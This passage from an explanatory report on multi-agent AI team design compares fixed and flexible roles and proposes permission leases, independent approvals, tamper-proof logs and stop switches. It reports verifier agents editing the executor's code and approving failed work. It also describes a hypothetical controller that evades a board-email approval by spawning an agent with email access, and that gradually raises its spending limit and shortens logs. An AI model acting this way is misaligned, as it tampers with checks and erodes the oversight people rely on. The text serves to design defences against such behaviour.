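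A prompt is a weak way to enforce such a rule. *TeamBench* compared roles described only in prompts with roles enforced by file and tool permissions. Pass rates were about the same, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with enforced permissions. The pass rates alone did not show that some verifiers were changing the work they were supposed to judge.

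An approver with a separate role can still judge work badly. Verifiers in the same study approved 49% of the submissions that had failed an automatic check, or 22% if runs without a verdict count as refusals. In a test with one model, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. An approver that never sees the user's request, like the revenue reviewer, would delay the work and add little else.

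Limited permissions help even when nobody notices a mistake. An executor with read-only access can misunderstand "quarterly", but it can't corrupt the sales database.

A fixed team is also easier to test. If three agents can each take any of four roles, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 teams, and allowing one change during a run gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 sequences. In Dochkina's experiments, eight agents invented 5,006 different role names, so nobody could have tested every role in advance. A designer could still test limits that apply to every role, such as a rule that no agent can send an email without approval.

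Someone also has to answer for the result, since an agent can't be fired or sued. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share the rules, and open networks where nobody is in charge. In the first kind, the owner can change or stop any agent. If the revenue controller recruits an accounting firm's agent for help with fiscal years, the retailer loses that power over part of its team, and perhaps no person decided to give it up. Adding outside agents should therefore require a named person's approval.

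*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) takes the opposing view that rules written in advance fail once agents make thousands of decisions faster than people can review them. A manager who sets the goal may then keep formal authority while the agents make all the choices that matter. The argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, but it is a fair objection to rules that try to prescribe the right decision in every case. It has less force against limits on what agents can do, because a rule that only a person can release the board email works however quickly the agents decide.

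### Change the work, keep the limits

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) combines the two approaches. Software assembles a new team for each task and can change its members, tools and order of work during the task. The permission rules, the records and the means of stopping the agents stay fixed.

Zhu separates what an agent can see and use from what it may decide for the organisation, such as approving a result or granting access. An agent holds both on a lease for one task, and the lease ends when the task is finished, the time or budget runs out, or someone stops the work. Helpers that an agent creates get only some of its permissions and can't extend them. Every agent belongs to one of three groups.

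| Group | Job | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Do the work | The files and tools for the current task | Their own temporary workspace |
| Reviewers | Approve, reject or adjust work | One case at a time, after the software opens it | Permanent records, plans and permissions, within that case |
| Supervisors | Look for mistakes | Samples from all the records | Almost nothing, but they can raise a warning or stop a task |

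In this design, the revenue executor could take over the planning after finding the "fiscal_quarter" column, since operators do both planning and querying. However, it couldn't approve its own table. A separate agent turns the user's words into a task description and points out ambiguities, but it may not approve its own interpretation. The revenue planner approved its own interpretation when it settled on January without telling anyone.

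How much approval an action needs depends on how much harm it could do and whether anyone can reverse it. Agents can make routine, reversible changes under a standing policy. Changes that are serious or hard to reverse need a reviewer and a second, independent approval, which can come from a person. Software adds every accepted action to a log that agents can't edit, so a replacement agent can use the log to pick up the work. The stop switch keeps its own list of active leases and still works if the main records fail.

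Zhu built a prototype and ran small tests, but reports no results from them and does not claim that the design works better than others. Zhu lists experiments that could prove the paper wrong, including comparisons with a strong single agent, and predicts that separate reviewers may add more overhead than benefit on routine tasks. The protection depends on every tool and password going through the software that enforces the leases. One shared password for the email account would let an agent bypass that software.

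Dochkina proposes a similar division, also untested, in which only people can change the mission and values, the system can suggest new standards for people to approve, and agents control details such as batch sizes.

### A controller that can widen its own authority

Fixed limits are most important for the controller, because its job includes changing how the team works. Suppose it must deliver the revenue table by noon, and the person who approves emails to the board is at lunch. If the controller can create agents and choose their tools, it can bypass approval by creating a "delivery agent" with access to the email account. Its instructions to remove obstacles could lead it to do this, because the approval step is delaying the work.

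The change can also happen slowly. The controller might raise the amount it can spend without asking, then stop asking about a type of request that users have always approved, then shorten the log to save tokens. Each change may look sensible alone. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, add that a model update, a new system prompt or access to more tools can change how an agent behaves, sometimes without its users knowing. The controller may therefore become rather different from the system that someone originally approved.

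Restricting the controller to granting permissions it already has isn't a sufficient safeguard, because it can still combine them dangerously. If it makes the executor the reviewer after the table is finished, the team gains no new permissions, but the executor can now approve its own work. The software should check who worked on each item as well as who holds which role, and refuse any approval by an agent that helped produce the item.

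A controller should therefore be unable to change its own permissions and budget, the rules on who approves what, the log or the stop switch. It can request a change, and a named person can grant it for a limited time. Designers can test this by giving the controller a task it can finish only by breaking a limit. The controller should report that it can't finish, and the software should block any attempt to get around the limit.

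### Which conditions favour which design

The table below lists judgements, with the main reason for each in the last column. When two rows conflict, permissions and approvals should depend on how serious an error would be, and the division of work among the agents should depend on the other conditions. For example, a strong model given an unclear request may need freedom to change the plan, but it should still need approval to email the board.

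| Condition | Design it favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The task is clear and each step depends on the last | A single agent | Every team did worse at planning in Minecraft |
| The task is clear and splits into independent parts | A coordinator with fixed roles | Teams made their largest gains on financial analysis |
| The task is unclear and someone can explain it | One agent or controller that sees the whole request and asks before dividing the work | Early answers save the most rework, but nobody has compared this directly with a fixed team |
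| Errors are cheap and easy to undo | Flexible roles with few approvals | Waiting for approval can cost more than fixing a mistake |
| Errors are costly or permanent | Flexible work with fixed permissions and a separate, well-informed approver | The limits still apply if the agents misunderstand the task |
| The model is weak | Fixed roles with simple instructions | GLM-5 did worse when it chose freely, though this is one small test |
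| The model is strong | A single agent first, then self-chosen roles if the work needs a team | Claude gained slightly from free roles, while single agents often match teams |
| Feedback is cheap and reliable | Frequent submissions that no single agent can block | Recovery rose sharply in the Argonne study when the team submitted every cycle |
| Feedback is expensive, or a failed attempt does harm | A reviewer that holds work back until it passes stated checks | Fewer submissions save money and prevent damage, but give the team fewer chances to recover |
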